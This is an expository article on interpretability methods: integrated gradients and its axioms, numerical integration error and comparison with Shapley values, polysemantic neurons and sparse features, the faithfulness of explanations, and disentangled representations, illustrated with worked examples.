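# Integrated gradients, sparse features and disentangled representations as tools for interpreting neural networks

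## What the three methods try to explain

A neural network is a function with a very large number of constants, called weights, which training adjusts until the function does well on a set of examples. People choose the training procedure and the examples, but nobody writes down the rules that the finished network follows, and reading the weights one by one does not reveal them. Interpretability is the research field that tries to recover those rules, or at least enough of them to explain why a network gave a particular output. For example, a doctor who receives a diagnosis from a network may want to know which part of the scan produced it. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) had this use in mind when they introduced integrated gradients in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*.

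All three methods are meant to make neural networks easier to understand, but they explain different things. Integrated gradients assigns each input a share of a single prediction. Sparse autoencoders represent a network's internal activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Disentangled representation learning trains a model so that each number in its internal representation varies with one property of the data.

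### A network as a function built in layers

This section uses an invented image classifier as an example. Each image shows one square, circle or triangle on a black background. The shape is red, green or blue, and its size and position vary. Images are 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so the network takes 3,072 numbers as input. It returns a score between 0 and 1 for each shape. For a red square left of centre, it returns 0.9 for "square".

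A neural network computes its output through a series of layers, each made up of neurons. A neuron multiplies each number it receives from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. A common choice is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. For example, if a ReLU neuron with weights 1 and −2 and a constant of −0.1 receives 0.9 and 0.2, its sum is 0.9 − 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.4, so it outputs 0.4. If the second input rises to 0.6, the sum falls to −0.4 and the neuron outputs 0.

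A layer's activation for one image is the vector of its neurons' outputs, which is a point in a space with one axis per neuron. A direction in that space is a weighted combination of neurons, and a single neuron is the special case where one weight is 1 and the others are 0. An activation's value along a direction is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two vectors. For example, the activation (1, 2) has the value 1 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.8 = 2.2 along the direction (0.6, 0.8).

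The gradient of an output is a list of slopes, one per input. If raising a pixel's red value by 0.01 raises the "square" score by 0.002, the slope for that input is about 0.2. The slope describes only small changes to the current image and may be quite different for a less similar image.

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its own input. Its encoder turns the input into a code, and its decoder rebuilds the input from that code. A restriction on the code, such as requiring most entries to be zero, pushes the autoencoder towards a concise description. Each entry of the code is called a latent. A probe is a simple classifier, often a logistic regression, that researchers train on a network's activations to test whether they can read a given property, such as colour, from them.

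### Pixels, internal variables and factors

Suppose most of the squares in the training images were red. The network could then have reached its 0.9 by detecting corners and straight edges, the color red, or both. Someone who wants to know which can ask several questions about the network.

An attribution is a list of 3,072 numbers that measure how much each input contributed to this prediction, usually drawn as a map over the image. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes attribution as the narrow problem of splitting a single prediction into contributions, and distinguishes it from interpretability, which it defines as a property of the whole model. For the red square, a map that is bright along the outline would hint at edge detection, and one that is bright all over the square would hint at colour. Neither map would be conclusive, because the same red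 pixels carry both the colour and the outline. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, makes the general point that attribution shows which inputs matter but not how the network processes them.

Another question is which variables the network computes on its way to the score. For example, does something in the middle layers represent "red", and does the "square" score depend on it? These need separate tests, because a probe might predict colour from the activations almost perfectly even if the later layers don't use it. Testing whether they do requires an intervention, such as removing the "red" variable (an ablation) and checking whether the score drops, say from 0.9 to 0.3, or stays the same. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) similarly warn in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that a variable may fit the description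 researchers have given it and still play no part in the network's computation.

Such an internal variable is usually called a "feature", but the word has two meanings. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, note that in traditional machine learning a feature is an attribute of the input data, such as a pixel value, whereas in research on network internals it is a property that the network represents, such as the presence of a curve. Using "input" for the pixels and "feature" for the internal property avoids confusion. Barez and colleagues set a demanding standard for the internal sense, requiring that a feature both predict the presence of a concept and causally affect behaviour connected with it.

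Finally, one can start from the factors that generated the images, here shape, colour, size and position, and ask whether the network's code follows them. If it does, one latent changes with the square's colour but not with its size or position. *Disentangled Representation Learning* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with Shape3D, a standard set of artificial scenes with six factors: the size, shape and colour of an object, the colours of the wall and the floor, and the viewing angle.

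The features a network uses can differ from the factors underlying its data. A classifier that only has to name shapes may discard colour in its early layers, so that none of its later variables follows colour, even though colour is a factor of the images. A classifier may also rely on a variable such as "red or has corners", which strongly affects the score but matches no single factor. A list of the features that a network uses is therefore not, on its own, evidence that the network has recovered the structure of the data. Similarly, a code that follows the factors closely does not show which of them drove a particular prediction.

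### Why neurons are poor units to read

If a network has internal variables, looking for them in individual neurons works only some of the time. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied individual neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1. They found families of neurons that respond to curves at different orientations, and a neuron that responds to dogs' heads from any angle. But they also found one that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. To check whether these shared a subtle property, they generated images that activate the neuron strongly. The images contained whiskers and eyes, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no shared element.

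Neurons that respond to several unrelated properties are called polysemantic, and they are common. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) cites examples that Dreyer and colleagues found in the image classifier ResNet50. One neuron was highly active on lipstick and wild boars, and another on clock faces, tall ground-walking birds and combination locks. The Alignment Forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* mentions work by Geva and colleagues in which each neuron in a small language model fired on 3.6 identifiable patterns on average.

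The problem gets worse when one tries to follow a computation from layer to layer. Olah and colleagues point out that if two connected neurons have five meanings each, there are in effect 25 connections between them, which the single weight does not separate.

Training may produce such neurons partly because nothing forces a network to line up its features with its neurons. Suppose a layer has two neurons and no ReLU, so activations can be negative, and the network stores "red" along the direction (0.8, 0.6) and "square" along the perpendicular direction (−0.6, 0.8). A red circle then gives the activation (0.8, 0.6), a blue square gives (−0.6, 0.8), and a red square gives their sum, (0.2, 1.4). The second neuron is active for all three images, and the first is close to zero for the red square, although both properties are present. Reading the neurons one at a time is therefore misleading.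 Someone who knows the directions can recover both properties by measuring the activation along each, since the red square gives 0.16 + 0.84 = 1 along "red" and −0.12 + 1.12 = 1 along "square".

Shi and colleagues stress this case because polysemantic neurons are often taken as a sign of superposition, the storage of more features than a layer has dimensions. The example has two features and two dimensions, so a rotation is enough to make the neurons polysemantic. Barez and colleagues likewise treat superposition in large language models as an unproven hypothesis.

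Counts of polysemantic neurons also need careful interpretation. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) examines neurons in the language model GPT-2 that detect a particular word form. Of these neurons, 67.3 per cent did not distinguish between the word's senses, and only 0.1 per cent were selective for one sense. A neuron that fires on "bank" in sentences about both money and rivers looks polysemantic on some metrics, but it may simply be detecting the word. This weakens some of the statistics for language models, but it does not explain away the cat-and-car neuron, whose inputs share no common form.

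Most researchers have concluded that directions make better units of analysis than neurons. But a layer has a finite, known set of neurons and infinitely many directions, none of them labeled. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to try to find the useful directions without knowing in advance what they represent.

### Convincing explanations and faithful ones

An explanation can be convincing but wrong, whatever unit it uses. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) separate two qualities that earlier work had often conflated: plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. They ask the reader to imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's actual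 reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome here, because the judge would trust it without good reason.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that asking people to rate explanations cannot measure faithfulness. People who already understood the model would not need the explanation, and those who don't can only report whether it matches their expectations. Better decisions by users are also weak evidence that an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that highlights random content words when the model is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn when to trust the model, even though every highlight would misrepresent what the model relied on.

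Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, showed that the danger is real for image classifiers. They replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, one layer at a time starting from the output, and recomputed the attribution maps each time. A map that depends on what the network has learned should change. The maps from guided backpropagation, a popular variant of the gradient method, stayed the same however many layers they randomized. A simple edge detector, which uses no network, produced images similar to some of the maps.

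Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. After several stages of randomisation, its map still showed the outline of a bird, but the signs of the attributions had changed, and a rank correlation that takes sign into account fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. The attributions therefore did depend on the weights, even though the difference was not apparent by eye. The red square shows how this can happen. Integrated gradients multiplies an average slope by each pixel's difference from a reference image. If that image is black, every background pixel receives exactly zero whatever the weights are, so the map will tend to show a square even for a network that has learned nothing.

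Agreement with the model's outputs is a stronger test of an explanation than visual appeal, but a false explanation can still pass it. If every square in a test set is red and no other shape is, the rule "red means square" predicts the classifier's answers perfectly, even if the classifier only detects corners. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes this behavioural faithfulness from explanatory faithfulness, which requires a match with the mechanism inside the network. Testing the classifier on a blue square would expose the false rule. More generally, *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) requires that a check be capable of refuting the explanation.

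Jacovi and Goldberg do not expect any explanation to pass every such check. An explanation simplifies, so it will depart from the model on some inputs, and a critic who searches for a counterexample will generally find one. They therefore propose to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. An explanation may be faithful enough for one task or one region of the input space but not for another.

### Explaining a trained network or training a readable one

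Integrated gradients and sparse autoencoders are both applied to a network that has already been trained. Integrated gradients needs only a series of gradient computations. For a sparse autoencoder, researchers run the network on many inputs, record the activations of one layer, and train a second network to reconstruct them. If either method gives a poor result, the explanation is poor, but the original network's outputs don't change.

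Disentanglement has mostly been a way to train new models. The training objective includes a requirement that the representation be readable, which affects what the model learns. If training succeeded, one could inspect the model's latents directly, but this would not explain other networks already in use. A model that cannot meet the requirement may also perform worse.

Some researchers, including Cynthia Rudin, argue that models designed to be interpretable give more faithful explanations than any analysis done after training. Jacovi and Goldberg object that a claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" needs testing like any other. Their example is attention, a component of language models that assigns a weight to each word of the input. Many people read those weights as a built-in explanation until later work cast doubt on whether they reflect what drives the output. The objection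 seems right, and it also applies to disentangled codes, because a latent labelled "colour" must still track colour when the other factors vary.

Sparse features and disentangled representations are closer in aim than in method. Olah and colleagues saw two possible remedies for polysemantic neurons: to "unfold" a trained network into pure features, or to train networks that never develop such neurons. They described this as essentially the problem that the disentanglement literature studies, but added that this literature tended to look for known factors in generative models.

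Each method also has an ancestor outside the study of neural networks. Wang and colleagues trace early disentanglement methods to principal component analysis and independent component analysis. Independent component analysis takes several recordings that mix the same sources, such as those from microphones in a room full of talkers, and looks for a way to unmix them that makes the recovered sources statistically independent. Sparse autoencoders descend from sparse coding in neuroscience, which began with the idea that the brain describes a scene using a few active elements out of many. Bruno Olshausen and David Field tested this idea in 1996 by decomposing natural images the same way, and according to Barez and colleagues, the resulting patterns matched the activity of cells in the primary visual cortex surprisingly well. Integrated gradients comes from the economic problem of dividing the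 cost of a shared project among parties with different demands. Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley published a method for this in 1974. Sundararajan and colleagues note that if the network's output replaces the cost and the pixel values replace the demands, the shares this method assigns are the attributions of integrated gradients.

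## How integrated gradients divides a prediction among inputs

In a linear model, slopes are enough to explain a prediction. If the output is 2x₁ + 3x₂, multiplying each slope by its input gives two contributions that add up to the output. But a neural network is nonlinear, and its slope at the current input may be zero even when that input determined the prediction.

Sundararajan and colleagues show this with a network that has one input and one ReLU, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). The output equals x until x reaches 1, then stays at 1 because the ReLU outputs zero. Between x = 0 and x = 2, the output rises from 0 to 1, and x must account for the whole rise because it is the only input. Yet the gradient at x = 2 is zero, and so is the gradient multiplied by the input.

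This flattening is called saturation and is common in classifiers. Once the score for the red square reaches 0.9, making the square slightly redder may barely change the score, even though it would never have reached 0.9 without the square. Probabilities make the problem worse because they level off near 1. For this reason, *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (2026) computes attributions for the logit, the raw score before the network converts it into a probability. Using the logit removes the flattening at the output but not inside the hidden layers.

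Integrated gradients averages the slope along the path from a reference input, called the baseline, to the actual input. In the example, x goes from 0 to 2. The slope is 1 for half of the path and 0 for the other half, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which equals the rise in the output.

### The formula and why the attributions add up

Let F be the network's output, x the input and x′ the baseline, for example a black image. The attribution to input number i is

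IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

The variable α measures position along the path from the baseline to the input. At α = 0, x′ + α(x − x′) equals the baseline, and at α = 1 it equals the input. With a black baseline, α = 0.3 gives the picture of the red square at 30 per cent of its brightness. The fraction in square brackets is the slope of the output with respect to input i at that point on the path, and the integral averages this slope over the whole path. The factor in front is the change in input i from its baseline value, and multiplying by it converts the average slope into an amount of output. A negative result means that moving this input away from its baseline value lowered the score, on balance.

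The attributions always sum to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. To see why, follow the output along the path and write g(α) = F(x′ + α(x − x′)). When α increases a little, every input moves at once, input i at the rate xᵢ − x′ᵢ. By the chain rule, the output then changes at the rate

g′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ

By the fundamental theorem of calculus, integrating g′ from 0 to 1 gives g(1) − g(0), which is F(x) − F(x′). Integrating the right-hand side term by term gives the attributions, so they add up to the change in output. This still holds if F has kinks, such as those of a ReLU, as long as the path crosses them at isolated points, because single points contribute nothing to an integral.

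If the black image scores 0.05 for "square" and the red square scores 0.9, the 3,072 attributions sum to 0.85. When the baseline scores close to zero, one can read the attributions as shares of the prediction. But completeness fixes only the total, so a rule that gave all 0.85 to a single pixel would also satisfy it.

A product shows how the method splits credit between inputs that interact. For F = x₁ × x₂ at (2, 3) with baseline (0, 0), the path runs through the points (2α, 3α) as α goes from 0 to 1. The slope with respect to x₁ is x₂ = 3α, which averages 1.5, so x₁ receives 2 × 1.5 = 3. The slope with respect to x₂ is x₁ = 2α, which averages 1, so x₂ receives 3 × 1 = 3. The total is 6, as completeness requires. The product would be 0 if either input were 0, and the method divides it equally even though one input is larger.

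### Computing the integral

For most networks the integral has no usable closed form, so a program approximates it with a sum. The program picks m evenly spaced points on the path, computes the gradient at each, averages the gradients and multiplies by x − x′. Each gradient takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, which gives the derivatives for all inputs at once. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points are usually enough to bring the error within 5 per cent. They advise developers to check that the attributions sum to roughly F(x) − F(x′), and to add points if they do not.

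Their version of the sum takes the gradient at the far end of each interval. In the product example, this gives each input 3 + 3/m instead of 3. Ten steps yield 3.3 each and a total of 6.6, which is 10 per cent too high, and a hundred steps yield 3.03 each. *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* (2026) shows that the error in the total for this kind of sum is at most L × d² / (2m), where d is the distance from baseline to input and L is an upper limit on how fast the gradient changes along the way. For the product, L is 1 and d² is 4 + 9 = 13, so the bound is 6.5/m, close to the true error of 6/m. The bound assumes a gradient without jumps, and a ReLU network's gradient does jump, but it still shows that the sum needs more steps when the gradient varies a lot between baseline and input.

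Swain and Singhi (2024) measured the error in a real network in *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation*. They ran integrated gradients on about 40,000 photographs that the image classifier InceptionV3 had classified correctly, and calculated the difference between the sum of the attributions and the change in output as a fraction of that change. They then used 200 images to estimate where the gradient changes fastest, and repeated the runs with points placed there.

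| Steps | Error with evenly spaced points | Error with optimised points |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 70.8% | 40.4% |
| 32 | 37.4% | 22.3% |
| 64 | 16.6% | 12.3% |
| 128 | 6.6% | 6.5% |

Even with 128 steps, well inside the recommended range, the average error was above the 5 per cent target. The gradient changed most at around α = 0.1, when the darkened photograph first became bright enough for the network to recognise, and few of the evenly spaced samples fell there. Optimising the placement of samples helped a good deal with few steps but hardly at all with 128.

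Other networks need far fewer or far more steps, so a number that works for one model may not work for another. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) traces contributions through a network's internal paths. For images of the digit 3, the error in the total was already below 1 per cent with eight steps, the fewest tried. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) tested between 100 and 1,500 steps on language models with seven to eight billion weights. Results for Falcon, Llama and Mistral settled at about 500 steps, while those for Qwen were more erratic, and the experiments used 1,000 for it.

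If the function is smooth, a better summation rule can reduce the number of steps needed. Taking the gradient at the middle of each interval gives the exact answer for the product in a single step. At (1, 1.5) the slopes are 1.5 and 1, and multiplying them by 2 and 3 gives 3 and 3. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (Feng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea to a whole network. It replaces the ReLUs of a graph network (a network that takes in nodes and their connections, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule) with quadratic functions, so that the output is a polynomial of known degree. Gauss–Legendre quadrature, a standard rule, can then compute the integral exactly, apart from rounding, from only eight well-chosen points. Accuracy fell by under one percentage point on four of five datasets and rose slightly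 on the fifth. But the guarantee does not hold for networks with ReLUs or attention, so the method doesn't help with most models already in use.

The sum check can miss errors in the individual attributions. If a program wrongly returned 4 and 2 for the product, the total would still be 6. Swain and Singhi point out that positive and negative errors cancel in the sum, so the measured gap is only a lower bound on the combined error, and the individual attributions can be wrong even when the gap is small. Doubling the number of steps and seeing whether the individual values change is a useful additional check.

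Attributions can also be badly wrong even when their ranking is stable. *XU-RS* (Achara, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) attributes a language model's uncertainty, on a scale from 0 to 1, to the words of a question. It uses a variant of integrated gradients that averages over several baselines and samples the path at random. The test covered only four cases. Increasing the number of samples left the ranking of the words almost unchanged, with a median correlation of 0.995, but the sum of the attributions was off by a median of 0.065, and by 0.64 when the baseline was all zeros. Summing over many more points along the path reduced the largest gap for one type of baseline to about 0.00001.

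### Images, text and tables

For an image, the usual baseline is a black image, and adding up each pixel's three colour attributions gives a map. Sundararajan and colleagues made such a map for a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. The attributions were concentrated on a few spots that appeared to be lesions, with positive values around their edges and negative values inside. This suggested to them that the network uses the boundary of a lesion.

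A language model turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a vector of numbers called an embedding. Because there is nothing halfway between two words, integrated gradients interpolates between embeddings instead. The intermediate vectors generally don't match any actual word. Sundararajan and colleagues use all-zero embeddings as the baseline, while *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* uses the embedding of the end-of-text token.

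Integrated gradients gives one attribution per coordinate of each vector, often thousands per token, and there is more than one way to combine them. Adding them keeps the signs and preserves completeness. Achara and colleagues do this to check the total, but they rank tokens by the length of the attribution vector, which is never negative and does not add up to the change in output. Two published word scores may therefore differ only because one method counts opposing evidence as negative and the other does not.

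When the baseline is a text, a difference in length between it and the input can make the attributions misleading. Achara and colleagues compared medical questions about invented illnesses with and without a decisive test result. In one case, adding the result lowered the model's uncertainty by 0.479. To interpolate between the two texts, they had to fit the shorter one to the positions of the longer one. This changed the model's output for the shorter text so much that the decrease became an increase of 0.003. The attributions summed almost exactly to that increase, so they passed the sum check but didn't explain the original decrease.

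In tabular data each input is a measured quantity, so an attribution shows how much the input's departure from its baseline value moved the output. Completeness matters most here, because people often use the output as an amount rather than a label. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a model that sets insurance premiums from credit data. In *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) used a network that forecasts the three variables of the Lorenz-63 system, a simple chaotic model from weather research. They took the average state as the baseline and computed attributions separately for each forecast variable. Summed over all three outputs, the scores showed that y was the most important input, but not that this was mostly due to its effect on one output, z.

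### A fault in a chemistry network

The most instructive application in the 2017 paper is in drug discovery. The networks predict whether a molecule will act on a target such as a protein, from a list of properties for each atom and each pair of atoms. The baseline sets all these properties to zero. In one molecule, pairs of atoms joined by a bond contributed 46 per cent of the score and all other pairs −3 per cent, a comparison that makes sense only because the attributions add up.

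Sundararajan and colleagues noticed that, in a network called W1N2, several atoms in the same molecule had identical attributions even though they were bonded to different atoms. A chemist would expect an atom's surroundings to matter. They found that the architecture did not fully combine information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms, so any two atoms of the same type with the same number of bonds of each kind contributed identically, whatever they were attached to.

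This is better evidence than a map that looks sensible, because the surprising attributions suggested a specific fault that the network's design independently confirmed. Attributions for the question classifier in the same paper suggested a similar fault, with the name "charles" pushing it towards predicting a yes-or-no answer, but the paper reports no separate test of whether changing the name would have changed the prediction.

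### Cheaper ways to divide a prediction

The simplest alternative is gradient times input, which is equivalent to integrated gradients with a zero baseline and one step. It requires only one gradient computation. For the product, it attributes 2 × 3 = 6 to each input, a total of 12, although the output is 6. It attributes zero to the input of the saturated ReLU.

DeepLIFT avoids saturation without a long sum. It runs the network on the input and on a baseline, and at each neuron it replaces the slope with the change in the neuron's output divided by the change in its input. In the ReLU example, the neuron's input falls from 1 to −1 and its output from 1 to 0, a ratio of 0.5. Carrying this ratio back to x and multiplying by the change in x, which is 2, gives the correct attribution of 1 in one backward pass. Such ratios, unlike slopes, do not obey the chain rule in general, so two networks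 that compute the same function through different layers can receive different attributions. Sarpong and Commey report that on networks of linear layers and steadily rising functions, the basic DeepLIFT rule approaches integrated gradients as the differences between input and baseline shrink. This equivalence does not hold for networks with attention layers.

Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the output score backwards through the network, dividing each neuron's share among the neurons that fed it in proportion to their contributions. Its results depend on the rule for that division. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, note that one common version, the epsilon rule, equals gradient times input up to a scaling factor, if one ignores the small constant added to avoid dividing by zero. This version does not solve the saturation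 problem, although Sundararajan and colleagues credit relevance propagation with solving it. At x = 2 the hidden ReLU outputs zero, so it receives no share of the score to pass back to x.

Higgs and colleagues measured how closely such methods agree on their weather example. Gradient times input had a correlation of 0.95 with the epsilon rule, but 0.68 with a rule that passes back only positive contributions. Integrated gradients and Shapley values, a game-theoretic way of sharing credit, formed a separate group. This separation is partly due to the reference point, since gradient times input implicitly uses zero, while Higgs and colleagues used the average state for integrated gradients.

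## The axioms and the claim that the method is unique

Many ways of dividing a prediction satisfy completeness, so choosing one needs another justification. Sundararajan and colleagues first considered testing methods by experiment. One common test scrambles the pixels with the highest attributions and measures how far the score drops. But the scrambled image may be unlike anything in the training data, and the score may drop for that reason alone. Another test measures how much of the attribution falls inside a box drawn around the object, but this penalises a correct attribution if the network uses the background. They found no test that could separate the faults of an attribution method from those of the network or the altered images, so they turned to axioms, which are properties they thought any attribution method should have.

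### The axioms

Besides completeness, the argument uses five axioms.

| Axiom | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (a) | If input and baseline differ in one variable and the outputs differ, that variable gets a non-zero attribution | For 1 − ReLU(1 − x), going from 0 to 2, x must not get 0 |
| Sensitivity (b), or dummy | A variable that never affects the output gets zero | For F = x₁², x₂ gets 0 |
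| Implementation invariance | Networks with the same output for every input get the same attributions | x and ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) |
| Linearity | Attributions for aF + bG are a times those for F plus b times those for G | The average of two networks gets the average of their maps |
| Symmetry preservation | If swapping two variables never changes the output, and they have equal values in the input and in the baseline, they get equal attributions | For the sigmoid of x₁ + x₂, going from (0, 0) to (1, 1), x₁ and x₂ get the same |

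Plain gradients fail sensitivity (a) because of saturation. DeepLIFT fails implementation invariance, which Sundararajan and colleagues show with the networks ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)) and ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂)). Both output x₁ − 1 − ReLU(x₂) when that is positive and 0 otherwise, so at (3, 1) both output 1. Between the baseline (0, 0) and this point, the input to the first network's outer ReLU rises by 2, from −1 to 1, but its output rises by only 1. DeepLIFT therefore halves each contribution and attributes 1.5 to x₁ and −0.5 to x₂. In the second network, the outer ReLU's input and output both rise from 0 to 1, so DeepLIFT keeps the full contributions of 2 and −1. Integrated gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks because it depends only on the gradients of the overall function.

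### Why the route matters

Integrated gradients follows a straight line from the baseline to the input, but other routes are possible. If γ(t) is the point that a route has reached at time t, the corresponding path method gives input i

Aᵢ = ∫₀¹ [∂F(γ(t)) / ∂xᵢ] × γᵢ′(t) dt

A path method moves the inputs from a baseline to their actual values and adds up the changes in output that each input causes along the way. Sundararajan and colleagues claim that only path methods satisfy implementation invariance, sensitivity (b), linearity and completeness. For proof, they cite Eric Friedman's 2004 theorem about sharing the cost of a joint project.

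Different routes can give very different attributions. Take F = x₁ × x₂ at (2, 3), with baseline (0, 0). If x₁ moves first, the product stays at 0 because x₂ is still 0. When x₂ then rises to 3, the product rises to 6 and x₂ gets all of it, so the attributions are (0, 6). Moving x₂ first gives (6, 0), and the straight line gives (3, 3). Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, describe such attributions as areas. On a graph with x₁ on the horizontal axis, x₁ gets the area under the route and x₂ gets the area above it, and here the two areas form a rectangle of area 6. A suitable curve can split that area in any proportion between the two extremes.

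Sundararajan and colleagues use symmetry preservation to single out the straight path. Suppose a path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) leaves the diagonal, so that x₁ is greater than x₂ between the points (a, a) and (b, b). They define a function equal to (x₁ − a)(x₂ − a) on that stretch and constant before and after it. Swapping the variables does not change this function, so they should get equal attributions. But x₂ gets more, just as it got everything when x₁ moved first. Only the diagonal gives equal attributions for every such function.

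### Shapley values

The uniqueness claim covers only methods that use a single route. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that an average over several routes can satisfy the same axioms. The best-known example is the Shapley value. In the version called baseline Shapley, the inputs switch from their baseline values to their actual values one at a time. Each input's attribution is the change in output when it switches, averaged over all possible orders. For the product, this is the average of (0, 6) and (6, 0), which is again (3, 3).

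*Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) shows that the two methods agree on all plain products and on sums in which each term depends on one variable. They disagree on x₁ × x₂², which equals 18 at (2, 3). Integrated gradients assigns 6 to x₁ and 12 to x₂, while baseline Shapley assigns 9 to each.

The two methods disagree more sharply on min(x₁, x₂), the smaller of two numbers, at (1, 3). On the straight line from (0, 0), x₁ is always the smaller, so integrated gradients gives the attributions (1, 0). In the Shapley calculation, whichever input switches first changes nothing and the other raises the minimum to 1, so each gets 1/2 when averaged over the two orders.

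The difference comes from the size of the steps. The Aumann–Shapley method, on which integrated gradients is based, extends the Shapley value to quantities that vary continuously. Suppose x₁ rises in 100 steps of 0.01 and x₂ in 300 steps of the same size, all in random order. Then x₂ is larger than x₁ nearly all the time, so x₁ gets nearly all the credit. As the steps shrink, the average attribution over all orders approaches (1, 0).

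Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between the two answers "somewhat subjective". It is better to choose based on what the attributions are for. If someone can adjust the inputs slightly, only x₁ matters, because moving x₂ from 3 to 2.9 doesn't change the output. If each input is either present or absent, removing either one brings the output to 0, so an equal split makes more sense.

Adding further axioms does not avoid this choice. *Unified Shapley Framework to Explain Prediction Drift* (2021) lists four axioms that both methods satisfy, one that only baseline Shapley satisfies (demand monotonicity), and one that only integrated gradients satisfies (proportionality). *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) defines these last two axioms. Demand monotonicity requires that if the output never falls when an input rises, raising that input must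 not lower its attribution. Integrated gradients violates this for the function min(x₁, x₂). When x₁ rises from 1 to 4 and x₂ stays at 3, the output rises from 1 to 3, but the attribution to x₁ falls from 1 to 0.

Proportionality requires attributions to be proportional to the inputs' values when the output depends only on the sum of the inputs and the baseline is zero. Baseline Shapley violates it for ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 3) at (1, 3). Integrated gradients gives 0.25 and 0.75, but baseline Shapley gives 0.5 each, because neither input can activate the neuron alone.

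The choice between integrated gradients and baseline Shapley can also depend on practical limits. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 inputs, so baseline Shapley needs about 10,000 runs of the network for even a single ordering of the inputs. But integrated gradients needs slopes, which models built from decision trees do not have, so Feng and colleagues favour baseline Shapley for tabular data. In their simulations with ReLU networks, the two methods did not differ greatly.

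The Shapley value has its own uniqueness theorem, but this doesn't single out one method either. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that one must first decide what it means for an input to be absent, and that different choices give such different attributions that the theorem becomes "meaningless". One version averages the model's output over the training examples that match the known inputs. They apply it to a model that computes y² and ignores x, for an example with x = 5 and y = 5. These values are rare and occur only together, so knowing x identifies the example as well as knowing y does. The method therefore attributes 11.25 to each variable, although x has no effect on the model's output.

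### Friedman's theorem and its assumptions

Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, found that Friedman's theorem does not apply to neural networks. The theorem is about sharing costs. It assumes that the cost function is smooth, is zero when nobody asks for anything and never falls when someone asks for more, and that no share is negative. Under these assumptions, the only methods that satisfy completeness, linearity and sensitivity (b) are averages of monotone path methods, whose paths never double back. A network's output can fall when an input rises, so its attributions must be allowed to be negative, and the three axioms then no longer exclude paths that double back.

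The counterexample uses the function x₁ × x₂ with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 0). The route goes from the baseline up to (0, 1), across to (1, 1) and down to (1, 0). The product stays at 0 on the way up, rises to 1 as x₁ increases, and returns to 0 as x₂ decreases, so the attributions are (1, −1). This method satisfies all the axioms in the claim. But for a function that never decreases, a route that moves only towards the input cannot give a negative attribution, and neither can an average of such routes.

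Sensitivity (a) rules out this detour. For x₁x₂ − x₁, the same route gives x₁ no attribution, although only x₁ has changed and the output has fallen by 1. But the axiom does not rule out another route, described by Lundstrom and colleagues, that circles the rectangle between baseline and input before following the diagonal. If only one input changes, the rectangle collapses to a line and that input gets the whole change, as sensitivity (a) requires. For the product x₁x₂ at (2, 3), this route gives attributions of (−3, 9).

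Lundstrom and colleagues repair the claim by adding an axiom called non-decreasing positivity. It says that if the output never falls as inputs move from their baseline values towards their actual values, no attribution may be negative. For smooth functions, the only methods that satisfy this axiom along with completeness, linearity and sensitivity (b) are again averages of monotone path methods. The proof adds a linear function steep enough to make the total non-decreasing, applies Friedman's theorem, and then uses linearity to subtract the added function's attributions. The result extends to ReLU networks if the paths do not run along the kinks. Even a straight path can violate this condition. For max(x₁, x₂), the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) lies entirely on the kink, so integrated gradients is undefined.

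Their paper leaves open whether only averages of path methods of any kind satisfy the original axioms without the new one. Even the repaired result does not single out integrated gradients, because baseline Shapley is also an average of monotone path methods.

### Curved routes that preserve symmetry

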